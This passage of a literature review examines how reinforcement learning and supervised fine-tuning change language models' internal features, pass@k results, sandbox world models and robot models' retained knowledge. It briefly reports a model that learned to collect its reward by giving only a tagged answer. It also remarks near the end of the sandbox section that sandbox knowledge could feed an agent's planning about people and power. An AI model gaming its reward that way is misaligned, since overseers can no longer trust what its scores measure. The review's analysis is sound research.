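The contrast may be partly due to the size of the training steps. The learning rate for SFT was 50 times the rate for RL, and in Jain and colleagues' counting experiments, a tenfold difference in learning rate could determine whether a model kept an old skill. Shi and colleagues used fairly typical settings for each method, so their result is a reasonable guide to common practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from rewards.

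Shi and colleagues also tracked the 50 most distinctive features through training, and report that this set stabilized early under SFT but kept changing under RL. This finding is weaker because it depends on matching features across five separately trained crosscoders, and they warn that such features are not directly comparable. Even the most distinctive features under RL were barely distinctive, so small errors could easily reorder them.

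### Are the new features new?

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, give a reason to distrust counts of new and dropped features. They compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, using a crosscoder that, like Shi and colleagues', penalises strong features. The crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of these labels were wrong.

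A crosscoder can wrongly show a concept as absent from the base model for two reasons. The penalty grows with the size of a feature's direction in each model, so when a concept is weaker in the base model, training can shrink the base direction to zero even though the concept is still there. The crosscoder can also describe the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of other features in the base model. A crosscoder that kept only the strongest features largely avoided both errors. Minder and colleagues found similar errors in models trained with RL.

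The difference between SFT and RL probably holds despite this criticism, since a model whose features change more in strength should also produce more false labels. But some of the features that SFT appeared to drop may only have become weaker. Minder and colleagues add that no crosscoder can distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that features exclusive to one model also tend to mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret.

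### Features that carry transfer

Training on mathematics also raised the RL models' scores on most of the tests of science and common sense. From five sets of multiple-choice questions, Shi and colleagues picked the ones that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, to find out why. They looked for features that were stronger in the RL model just before it answered, and kept only those that stood out on all five sets. This left 50 features for the four-billion-parameter model and 16 for the seven-billion-parameter one.

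They then switched these features off in the RL models and, separately, fixed them at a high value in the base models. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. They had not used LogiQA or PIQA to choose the features.

| Questions | 4B RL model, features off | 7B RL model, features off | 4B base model, features high | 7B base model, features high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | −21.9 | +36.3 | +12.5 |
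| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | −24.4 | +36.0 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | −23.8 | +21.2 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | −44.4 | +38.0 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | −20.0 | +33.3 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA | −24.5 | −24.0 | +23.3 | +24.0 |
| PIQA | −17.6 | −11.8 | +28.2 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the knowledge they needed but did not activate it. If so, narrow training made existing knowledge more available, whereas this line of research usually looks for losses.

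The experiment shows that these features influence the models' answers, but it is weak evidence that they control a general ability to apply knowledge. The tests used only questions that the base model had failed and the RL model had passed, so the base model's score could only rise from 0% and the RL model's could only fall from 100%. Any disturbance that changed some answers would have moved both scores in the expected direction. PIQA questions have two options, so a base model that switched to guessing would have gained about 50 points, more than it gained from the chosen features. The team reports no comparison with randomly chosen features.

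### Scores at chance level

The benchmark scores behind this account have a related problem. CommonsenseQA has five answer choices per question, so guessing gives 20%. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, and after RL on mathematics it scored 50.5%. Mathematics problems are unlikely to have taught it that much common sense, especially since the same base model scored 78.5% on the science questions in SciQ. More likely, the base model couldn't handle the test format, and RL made it better at giving an answer. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 77.6% on CommonsenseQA, didn't improve with RL and ended at 76.1%.

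The same doubt applies to the losses under SFT. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA fell to 30.1% after SFT, which could mean that the model lost knowledge or that it picked up habits that interfered with answering.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, provide examples of such habits. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base by SFT and by RL on a set of mathematics problems they had compiled, which Shi and colleagues later used. On HaluEval, where the model has to judge whether a text contains made-up information, accuracy fell from 35.7% to 2.3% under one version of SFT. Guessing on these yes-or-no questions would score about 50%, so the drop to 2.3% suggests that most answers were in a form the test couldn't use.

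When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the SFT model's response was full of words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Training had changed the rank of 158 tokens in that response among the model's likely next tokens, compared with 14 in the RL model's response. The SFT model had evidently applied its style of mathematical reasoning to a task where it was useless, but this is little evidence of whether it could still write an email.

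The team also measured how far the models' activations had moved. At each layer, they recorded the average position of the activations along two main directions of variation, then averaged the result over all layers. The table compares the RL model with two SFT models, one that imitated solutions with long passages of reasoning and one that imitated shorter solutions. The last column gives the average score on four tests that need little reasoning, where the base model scored 45.7.

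| Training | Shift on mathematics | Shift on other reasoning | Shift on non-reasoning tasks | Non-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 | 53.2 |
| SFT, long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 21.1 |
| SFT, shorter solutions | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 | 29.0 |

RL moved the activations least on every kind of task, and Huan and colleagues take this as a reason RL preserves general abilities. But on the non-reasoning tasks, where the SFT models did badly, RL moved the activations almost as far as SFT on long reasoning did. Training on shorter solutions moved them three times as far as either, yet the resulting model scored higher than the one trained on long reasoning. The average position of the activations in two dimensions is evidently a poor guide to how much ability a model has lost.

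Differences in the outputs were clearer. On a set of instruction-following tasks, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on shorter solutions.

### One dictionary for the whole of training

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to match features between dictionaries. Its method, Fixed-SAE Track, trains one sparse autoencoder for each layer studied, using pooled activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints (copies saved during training). Each feature therefore has the same direction throughout, and its drift is the change in its average strength between the start and end of RL training.

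The main experiment followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 600 steps of RL on mathematics. The largest drift of any feature was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27, the last layer studied. The paper also lists drifts of up to 0.81 for single features at layer 27, apparently on another scale, so the trend across layers is more informative than the sizes. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols that mark off formulas. Features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

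This looks like a change in how the model lays out its work. To test that, Du and colleagues scored answers by strict accuracy, which requires the right number inside the tags needed for the RL reward, and by lenient accuracy, which requires only the right number. They then steered the base model by adding the directions of the strengthened features to its activations at layer 27.

| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Share of answers with tags |
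|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Base model, steered | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

Steering reproduced the full gain in strict accuracy without changing the weights, while random directions had no similar effect. Nearly all of the gain came from the tags. The scores and their error ranges are consistent with a test of only 120 problems, so the small differences in lenient accuracy could easily be due to chance. Doubling the steering strength reduced strict accuracy to zero.

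A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached through RL. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, compared with 61.4% after RL. The base model therefore already had much of the skill that RL appeared to add on GSM8K, but these results don't show the same for MATH-500.

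### Arithmetic features that RL keeps active

Besides formatting features, Du and colleagues identified a small set of features that the RL model needed for arithmetic. Removing the arithmetic features lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242 and barely affected its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

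The arithmetic features also existed in the base model, but they faded as it wrote out a solution, whereas in the RL model they stayed active. Forcing them to stay active in the base model added only 0.06 to its accuracy, compared with about 0.34 from RL. RL seems to have taught the model to keep an existing computation going, which a fixed change to its activations could not reproduce.

Reinforcement learning can narrow a model's behaviour on its training problems while other behaviour survives. In one long training run, a model's answers to those problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because it had learned to get the reward by giving only the answer in tags. It still wrote solutions of normal length for GSM8K and MATH-500 problems, and its arithmetic features were stable. Testing it only on the training problems would have wrongly suggested that it could no longer show its work.

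### Problems the base model could already solve

Du and colleagues next tested whether RL lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. They used a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The wrong answers came from greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. The researchers then had the base model try each problem 64 times with some randomness in its choice of tokens.

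| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 problems solved | 0.235 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The base model solved every one of these problems at least once, and on average nearly a quarter of its attempts succeeded. RL only had to make these solutions more likely, because the base model could already produce them. With 64 attempts, a model may sometimes reach the right number through faulty reasoning, but luck is unlikely to explain a success rate this high. The problems were easy, though, and the test is one small part of a wider dispute over pass@k, which the next section covers.

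Longer training gave a different result. Du and colleagues attribute the main run's apparent plateau to a learning rate that was falling towards zero. When they trained for 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, up from 0.300 in the base model. This suggests some improvement in reasoning as well as format. If the test again had 120 problems, as seems likely from the figures, the gain is 13 extra correct answers, which is encouraging but too few to rule out chance.

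### Why late layers change most

Du and colleagues find that drift grows towards the output, and they interpret this as a sign that RL makes a focused edit there. But in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) compared activations before and after training at seven depths, in 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. In 189 of the 190 runs with ordinary training, representations changed more at depths closer to the output. Because this pattern is so common, it can't reveal much about what a particular model has learned.

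Late layers are closest to the training signal and tend to receive larger updates. To remove this difference, Billa rescaled the updates after every step so that the weights in each layer changed by the same proportion. With equal updates, change no longer increased with depth in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model when it was trained on ordinary text prediction (the slope fell from 0.131 to zero). The trend became stronger in GPT-2, where the slope rose from 0.513 to 0.605, and it also appeared in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Unequal updates therefore explain part of the late-layer change, and how much they explain depends on the model.

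None of Billa's runs used RL, so the objection to Du and colleagues is an argument by analogy. It weakens the inference that knowledge in earlier layers is safe because RL concentrates on the output, but it doesn't affect their steering results, which show directly that the late formatting features matter. The objection also exposes a gap in Shi and colleagues' study, which examined only the middle layer and could have missed larger changes in later layers.

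### Stronger and more varied circuits

Not every study describes the effects of RL as small. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, looked at the connections between a model's components. In a transformer, the output of each component is added to a running total that all later components read, so every component has a link to every later one. Cutting a link would change the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the text. Zhang and colleagues estimated this change without cutting anything:

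importance ≈ −(gradient of the loss at the receiving component) · (output of the sending component)

They applied this to four pairs of models with about seven billion parameters, before and after further training, using mathematics problems that both models in a pair had solved. In the three pairs trained with online RL, in which the model learns from its own fresh attempts, the links usually became stronger on average and varied more in strength. The average strength rose by 2% to 20% in two of these pairs for the longest stretches of text analysed, depending on the model and the problems. Activity also depended less on a few dominant links. The fourth pair used DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers collected in advance, and showed no consistent increase.

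Zhang and colleagues suggest that RL activates circuits that were "dormant" after earlier training. That would fit the evidence that RL makes existing abilities easier to reach, although the changes look widespread by this measure and small by the others. A link can become more important without any new feature appearing, because the same information may have more influence on the answer. Training on mathematics alone also seems to have broadened the activity inside these models, at least while they were doing mathematics.

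All the models had gone through SFT before RL. SFT may have narrowed their activity, in which case RL could have restored some of what the base models had. Each model's loss was also calculated on its own text, so some of the difference could come from what the models wrote.

To test whether the stronger links cause better performance, the team trained a smaller model at two levels of randomness. At the lower level, the links changed more and the model scored 51.2% on GSM8K, compared with 36.5% at the higher level. But randomness affects everything a model learns from its attempts, so better training could have caused both the stronger links and the better scores.

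### What the dictionaries miss

A feature dictionary describes only part of a model's activity, so something that affects behaviour can change without appearing in any feature. The dictionary that Du and colleagues used left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, and they measured drift only at the last token of each prompt, before the model began to answer. Minder and colleagues closed 59% of the gap between a base model's outputs and a chat model's by replacing the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder reconstructed with the chat model's. Replacing only the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap.

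The loss of specialised knowledge is especially likely to go undetected, because a dictionary of 12,288 features is too small to have a separate entry for every rare disease or minor historical figure. The models in these studies also had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the training was short. Du and colleagues' main run lasted 600 steps, compared with more than 8,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

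It is also unclear whether RL can create a feature that the base model lacked altogether. In their paper, Du and colleagues announce a test of this on an artificial task whose features are known in advance, but they report no results.

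## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or knowledge of the training environment

If RL only makes existing abilities easier to reach, a trained model should solve nothing that its base model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem, they collect n attempts, count the c correct ones and compute

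pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose two of ten attempts are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them include no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. Pass@1 is only 0.2.

Training can move pass@1 and pass@k in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

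### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared RL-trained models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their starting models. They tested them on mathematics, programming and problems with images, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts.

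In one experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems and also tested it on 821 new ones. The table gives the percentage solved.

| RL steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
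| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After reinforcement learning (RL), the model was four times as likely to solve a training problem on the first attempt, but the number it could solve within 256 attempts fell by about 58. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the same base model solved 23 at least once. A version that other researchers had trained with RL solved 19, all among those 23. In programming, a trained model solved 20 problems, including one that its base model had not solved.

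Less varied answers explain only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's word choices random enough to match the base model's variety, it still solved fewer problems than the base model at large k. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

Yue and colleagues partly attribute the limit to the size of the action space. A program learning Go can find good moves by chance, but a language model chooses among so many possible texts that random exploration would almost never produce a valid proof. The model has to rely on what pretraining made likely, so RL mostly reinforces familiar kinds of solutions. By this argument, a smaller action space could make it easier to discover new solutions. The experiments didn't test that, because the models answered in free text and received no feedback until they had finished.

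### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with 1,024 attempts may get some right by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also valid. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL on mathematics. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times.

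The base model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and 2025, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems came out after the base model's training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised their solutions. The trained model had little or no advantage on two easier tests, whose problems the base model could solve in a few tries. It also showed no improvement on Minerva, a test that includes many physics problems.

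The stricter measure relies on a small model to judge proofs, and that model might be biased towards the style of models trained to reason at length. Wen and colleagues checked some of its hardest decisions by hand and found it fairly reliable. But Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school mathematics problems that their base model solved. Luck is also a poor explanation for the programming results, since a program has to pass every test. Lucky answers probably inflate base models' scores on AIME, but they can't explain the whole pattern.

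Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with valid reasoning, α the chance that valid reasoning gives the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. Before the algorithm rescales them, the average advantages are

valid reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)
flawed reasoning: −p(α − β)

If a model's reasoning is valid in 20% of attempts (p = 0.2), and it answers correctly 90% of the time with valid reasoning (α = 0.9) and 30% of the time with flawed reasoning (β = 0.3), valid reasoning has an average advantage of 0.48 and flawed reasoning has one of −0.12. Training therefore makes valid reasoning more common. The result assumes the model already reasons correctly some of the time. It explains how RL could make good reasoning more likely, which is compatible with Yue and colleagues' account, but not where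 an entirely new method would come from.

### Longer training and outside help

*ProRL* (2025), by Liu, Diao and colleagues, proposes that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu and Diao's team suspected that training on a single subject had stopped before real exploration could begin. *ProRL* reports new patterns of reasoning after prolonged training, but also acknowledges a loss in pass@k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), by Cai, Fang and colleagues, still cites it as evidence that long, carefully controlled RL can extend what a model can solve. *ProRL* is a reason not to treat results from short runs as a permanent limit, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

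Cai and colleagues focus on where a model's first success comes from. If a model solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average, about 97% of groups of eight attempts contain no success and so give no training signal. The model will therefore rarely learn from problems just beyond its reach during RL.

To get past this obstacle, the team first gave each model 256 attempts at every problem. They chose ten problems the model could barely solve and ten that were slightly too hard for it, fine-tuned it on a stronger model's solutions to these 20, and then trained it with ordinary RL. They repeated the whole procedure three times. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 percentage points above the original models. RL without the stronger model's solutions lowered it by 0.5 points.

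About 60 worked solutions seem to have made a large difference, though the main comparison doesn't include models that received the solutions without RL. Much of the improvement may have come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model's solutions raised scores for every number of attempts per problem they tested.

The dispute is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so "unsolvable" can only mean unsolved in a practical number of attempts. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model gets each right 10% of the time. It will find the full solution once in ten billion attempts on average. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. The base model could already produce each step, but for practical purposes the ability to combine them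 is new.

For ordinary RL on problems with a single final answer, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view. Training mostly makes the model more reliable, and some rare solutions are lost. Du and colleagues' test of 29 problems, all of which the base model could already solve, also supports this view. Nobody has shown whether the lost solutions are gone from the model or are still there but no longer produced.

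### How well language models simulate an environment

Unlike a mathematics problem, a sandbox responds to every action the model takes. A failed command produces an error message, which may contain information the model never had. Ordinary outcome-reward training doesn't require the model to predict these responses, but the model may learn to anticipate them if doing so helps it succeed.

Pretraining already supplies part of a model's knowledge of the training environment. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models predict the exact reply to an action in five text-based environments. One of these, ALFWorld, simulates a household. A typical action is "go to sidetable 1", and the reply lists the objects there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 65% of ALFWorld replies correctly without examples and 77% after seeing three. A seven-billion-parameter model reached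 99.9% after supervised fine-tuning on records of actions and replies from the environment.

Some of that improvement must come from learning the environment's phrasing, because a correct prediction in different words counted as wrong. The fine-tuned model also received a full description of the household at the start. It scored lower where the possible replies were more varied, with 79% in an online shop and 49% for the output of various software tools.

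To test whether small errors added up, the team then let agents complete tasks inside the fine-tuned model's simulation and replayed the same actions in the real environment. In ALFWorld, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents that had worked in the real environment. In the shop, the figure was 67%. This is good evidence that a language model can learn the rules of a small sandbox almost completely. But these models were trained as simulators on recorded interactions, so the results don't show what an agent learns from reward alone.

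Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in a later survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, that many models of websites predict only what an action changes. A page can contain thousands of words, and one click changes only a few of them. A model may therefore predict changes accurately without being able to reproduce the whole page.

### What reward alone can teach

In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used RL to train an eight-billion-parameter language model on Sokoban, mazes and a taxi game, without asking it to predict anything. They multiplied the reward for success by the share of actions that changed the game's state, which discouraged aimless moves. The model could act, see the result and act again, but they gradually reduced the number of turns it was allowed during training.

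For the final test, the model had to write out its whole plan without seeing any results. Its success rate in Sokoban rose from 3.3% to 78.6%, while a model that had practised only complete plans, with no feedback along the way, reached 49.1%. On maps 50% larger, the first model scored 52.7% and the second 2.3%. To plan this well without feedback, a model has to work out where each push will leave the boxes, so the first model probably learned to simulate the game. However, Shu and colleagues didn't examine its activations, and average success rates can't show whether the original model could have found the same plans if given hundreds of attempts.

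The model trained on Sokoban also improved slightly on two tests unrelated to the game, from 72.4 to 73.1 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and from 59.9 to 62.2 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Without scores on these tests for the comparison models, it is unclear whether interaction caused the gains. Still, the model showed no sign of losing general knowledge. It could write freely while reasoning, so its output was not restricted to the game's few moves.

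The method's results also depended on the starting model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned from the same kind of interaction but did not get better at planning without feedback.

### Rewarding correct predictions

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* adds prediction as a separate stage of training. The model reads the history and an action, reasons about what will happen, and writes the reply it expects from the environment. A second model turns the predicted and real replies into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. The prediction earns a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough, so its wording can differ from the real reply's.

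The experiments used ALFWorld and τ²-Bench, where the model acts as a customer service agent with software tools. The table gives average success rates in percent.

| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1 | 32.2 |
| Reward for prediction | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Reward for task success | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Imitation of real replies, then reward for task success | 80.4 | 40.3 |
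| Reward for prediction, then reward for task success | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Learning to predict made the model a better agent, even though it received no reward for completing tasks. The format-only comparison used the same data and the same amount of training, so exposure to the environment and tidier output don't explain the gain. On τ²-Bench, the share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist, fell from 24.9% to 8.8%.

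In ALFWorld, outcome reward alone produced most of the improvement, and prediction added another 6.9 points. The combined method's extra stage of training could have helped by itself, but an extra stage of imitating the real replies brought no gain there, so how the model learned to predict seems to matter.

These gains show better knowledge of the sandbox, or at least better use of it, because each model was trained and tested in the same environment. Tests outside the sandbox showed small losses. The MMLU scores in the opening section came from this experiment and compared two ways of teaching prediction, imitation of real replies and RL. Imitation also lowered one model's GPQA-Diamond score from 32.8 to 25.3, while RL lowered it to 28.8. The forgetting tests didn't include a model trained only for task success, so they can't show whether learning to predict reduces general knowledge more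 than learning to act does.

Weight changes partly answer this question. When the prediction stage used RL, the two stages together substantially changed about the same share of weights as task training alone. Using imitation for the prediction stage instead changed many more.

### Rehearsing without an environment

In *EnvACE*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model without an environment. The model writes a tool call, makes up the tool's reply itself, and continues from there. At the end, an automatic check or another language model scores the attempt, and RL reinforces both the actions and the made-up replies.

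An eight-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded on 36.7% of τ²-Bench tasks, compared with 31.2% after standard RL and 30.0% before training. When one model learned to act and a separate one learned to invent replies, the success rate was 35.5%, so sharing one set of weights helped only a little. The training tasks came from a different collection, and the model also improved on three other sets of tool-use tasks, so the gain transferred, but only to tasks of the same general kind.

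The model received no output from real tools during training, so it can't have learned new facts about tools that way. The only new information came from the tasks and the scores. Much of what Xu and colleagues call an internalised world model must therefore have come from pretraining. The experiment is better evidence that RL can teach a model to use what it knows about tools than that RL can add to that knowledge.

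The trained model could also rehearse a task privately before acting. Two rehearsals raised its τ²-Bench score from 31.4% to 38.0%, while rehearsals by the original model raised it only to 32.2%. The figures come from single runs, but they suggest that training made the rehearsals more useful.

### Transfer beyond the terminal

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web searches and phone apps, using more than ten million records of interaction. A judge model scored each prediction against the environment's real reply for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger of the two models averaged 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 before this training and 58.3 for GPT-5.4.

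In a separate experiment, the team used RL to train a smaller model to predict only terminal replies, then tested it on other environments too.

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| Web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Other software tools | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The Qwen Team concludes that the model learned general principles, such as how errors spread and how one change leads to another. That may be part of the explanation, but the gains outside the terminal appeared within the first ten steps of training. So few steps on terminal commands can hardly have taught the model much about web pages. It more likely learned how to answer as a simulator, which made its existing knowledge easier to use. Either way, training on one narrow environment improved predictions about others. The experiment didn't include a model trained only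 to complete terminal tasks, so it can't show whether outcome reward would have had the same effect.

The team also trained separate agents in its simulator, with ordinary rewards for completing tasks. In one experiment, the agents learned to search the web inside a fictional world where every fact was invented, so they couldn't answer from memory. The skill carried over to real searches. Agents trained in simulations designed to expose their weaknesses scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine.

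The search skill was useful outside the fictional world, though the facts of that world were not. Some of what an agent learns in a sealed coding sandbox can also apply elsewhere. File names and test data may exist only in the sandbox, but a command that deletes a folder works the same way on any similar computer.

### Adding a model of the sandbox

Learning about a sandbox and forgetting other things are separate changes that can occur in the same experiment. In the ALFWorld experiment, imitating real replies taught a model about a simulated household but lowered its scores on general tests. The Sokoban model, however, became far better at its game with no measured loss.

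A better score in the sandbox therefore doesn't show whether a model's knowledge has narrowed, and the model can learn about the sandbox while its general knowledge stays stable. If the model already represents people, computers and power, learning more about terminals gives it more knowledge it could use in planning, even if its actions during training had no effect outside the sandbox.

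## How much pretrained knowledge robot models lose, and where it goes

Robot models have to output movements instead of text, unlike coding models in a sandbox, and they show some of the largest apparent losses of pretrained knowledge. These losses are therefore the strongest evidence against the view that restricted training simply reuses what a model already contains. But robot models also learn mostly by imitation, from a far narrower range of scenes than the web offers, so the output format is only one possible cause.

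### From words to motor commands

A vision-language model (VLM) converts an image into visual tokens, processes them together with the tokens of a question, and answers in words. Developers turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA) by fine-tuning it to imitate recorded robot movements. Each training example pairs a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", with the movement the robot made next.

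In the simplest method, the VLM still produces one token after another. Developers redefine a small set of rarely used tokens as action tokens, which software converts into motor commands (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*). *How Do VLAs Effectively Inherit from VLMs?* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that divides each part of a movement into 256 equal steps, with one token for each. If a robot's hand can move up to five centimetres left or right at a time, each token covers about 0.4 millimetres. OpenVLA, a widely studied robot model with seven billion parameters, also produces its movements as tokens.

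Other models, such as π₀ (pi-zero), add a second network called an action expert, which reads the VLM's activations and produces continuous movements. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) give the usual training objective in *TwinBrainVLA*. Training mixes a recorded movement a₁ with random noise a₀, and the expert v learns to minimise

‖v(aₜ, t, h) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

where aₜ is the mixture, t is its position on the way from noise to movement, and h stands for the VLM's activations. In use, the expert starts with pure noise and repeatedly adjusts it in the predicted direction until it reaches a usable movement.

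With either method, ordinary robot training scores only the movements. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) notes that nothing in this objective stops training from overwriting the VLM's original representations. Some developers limit this overwriting by mixing questions about pictures into training or, as in *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026), by merging weights afterwards.

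### Answering by placing a cube

A robot can fail a task because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it handles objects poorly. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called Act2Answer to separate the two causes. Two pictures lie on a simulated table, and the robot answers each question by placing a cube on one of them. One instruction, for example, is "Put the cube on the more smiling person". The test has 1,720 questions in 12 categories, adapted from existing tests for VLMs. The robot gets each question twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, for a total of 3,440 attempts.

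The team tested seven VLAs this way and compared them with nine VLMs that answered in text. The table shows OpenVLA; Prismatic, the VLM its developers built it from; and Magma, a VLA trained on both robot data and tasks in pictures and text. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Category | Prismatic, in text | OpenVLA, with cube | Magma, with cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 94 |
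| Telling the time | 96 | 49 | 77 |
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 81 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 72 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Public information signs | 75 | 49 | 88 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 37 |
| State of an object | 61 | 49 | 59 |
| Attributes | 59 | 51 | 63 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 | 51 |

A robot that always hits one of the pictures but chooses at random would score about 50%. Most categories had 300 attempts, so a score must exceed 55.7% to count as better than guessing. The celebrity category had only 140, which raises the threshold to 58.3%. OpenVLA exceeds the threshold only for colour and shape. It averages 53.3% over the 12 categories, compared with 77.5% for Prismatic.

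Magma's results show that a robot model can answer questions about celebrities and traffic signs by moving a cube, so the test format can't explain all of OpenVLA's failures. But OpenVLA had little knowledge to lose in a few categories, because its base model, Prismatic, scored close to chance on counting and not far above chance on attributes and states.

### Words against cubes

The comparison is still uneven, because the VLMs only had to say whether an object was on the left or the right, while the robots had to interpret a command and carry it out. The team tested several VLMs with questions worded as commands, such as "Put cube on" followed by the object, but still had them answer in text. Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 86% to 55% on emotion and from 81% to 50% on symmetry. A change of wording can therefore lower a score by about 30 points without any further training. On celebrities,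 Qwen3-8B still scored 100%, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 100% to 73%. The check didn't include Prismatic, so it is unknown how much of OpenVLA's apparent loss comes from wording.

Movement habits can also hide a model's knowledge. On symmetry questions, the VLA SpatialVLA scored 90% with the pictures in one arrangement and 0% with them swapped, so it must have almost always chosen the same side. A robot with this habit will score about 50% across both arrangements, however much knowledge it has retained.

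PaliGemma, the VLM π₀ is built on, itself scored at chance, between 47% and 53% in every category. On colour it scored 47%, while π₀ scored 86%. Since PaliGemma was already at chance, these scores can't show that π₀ lost any knowledge.

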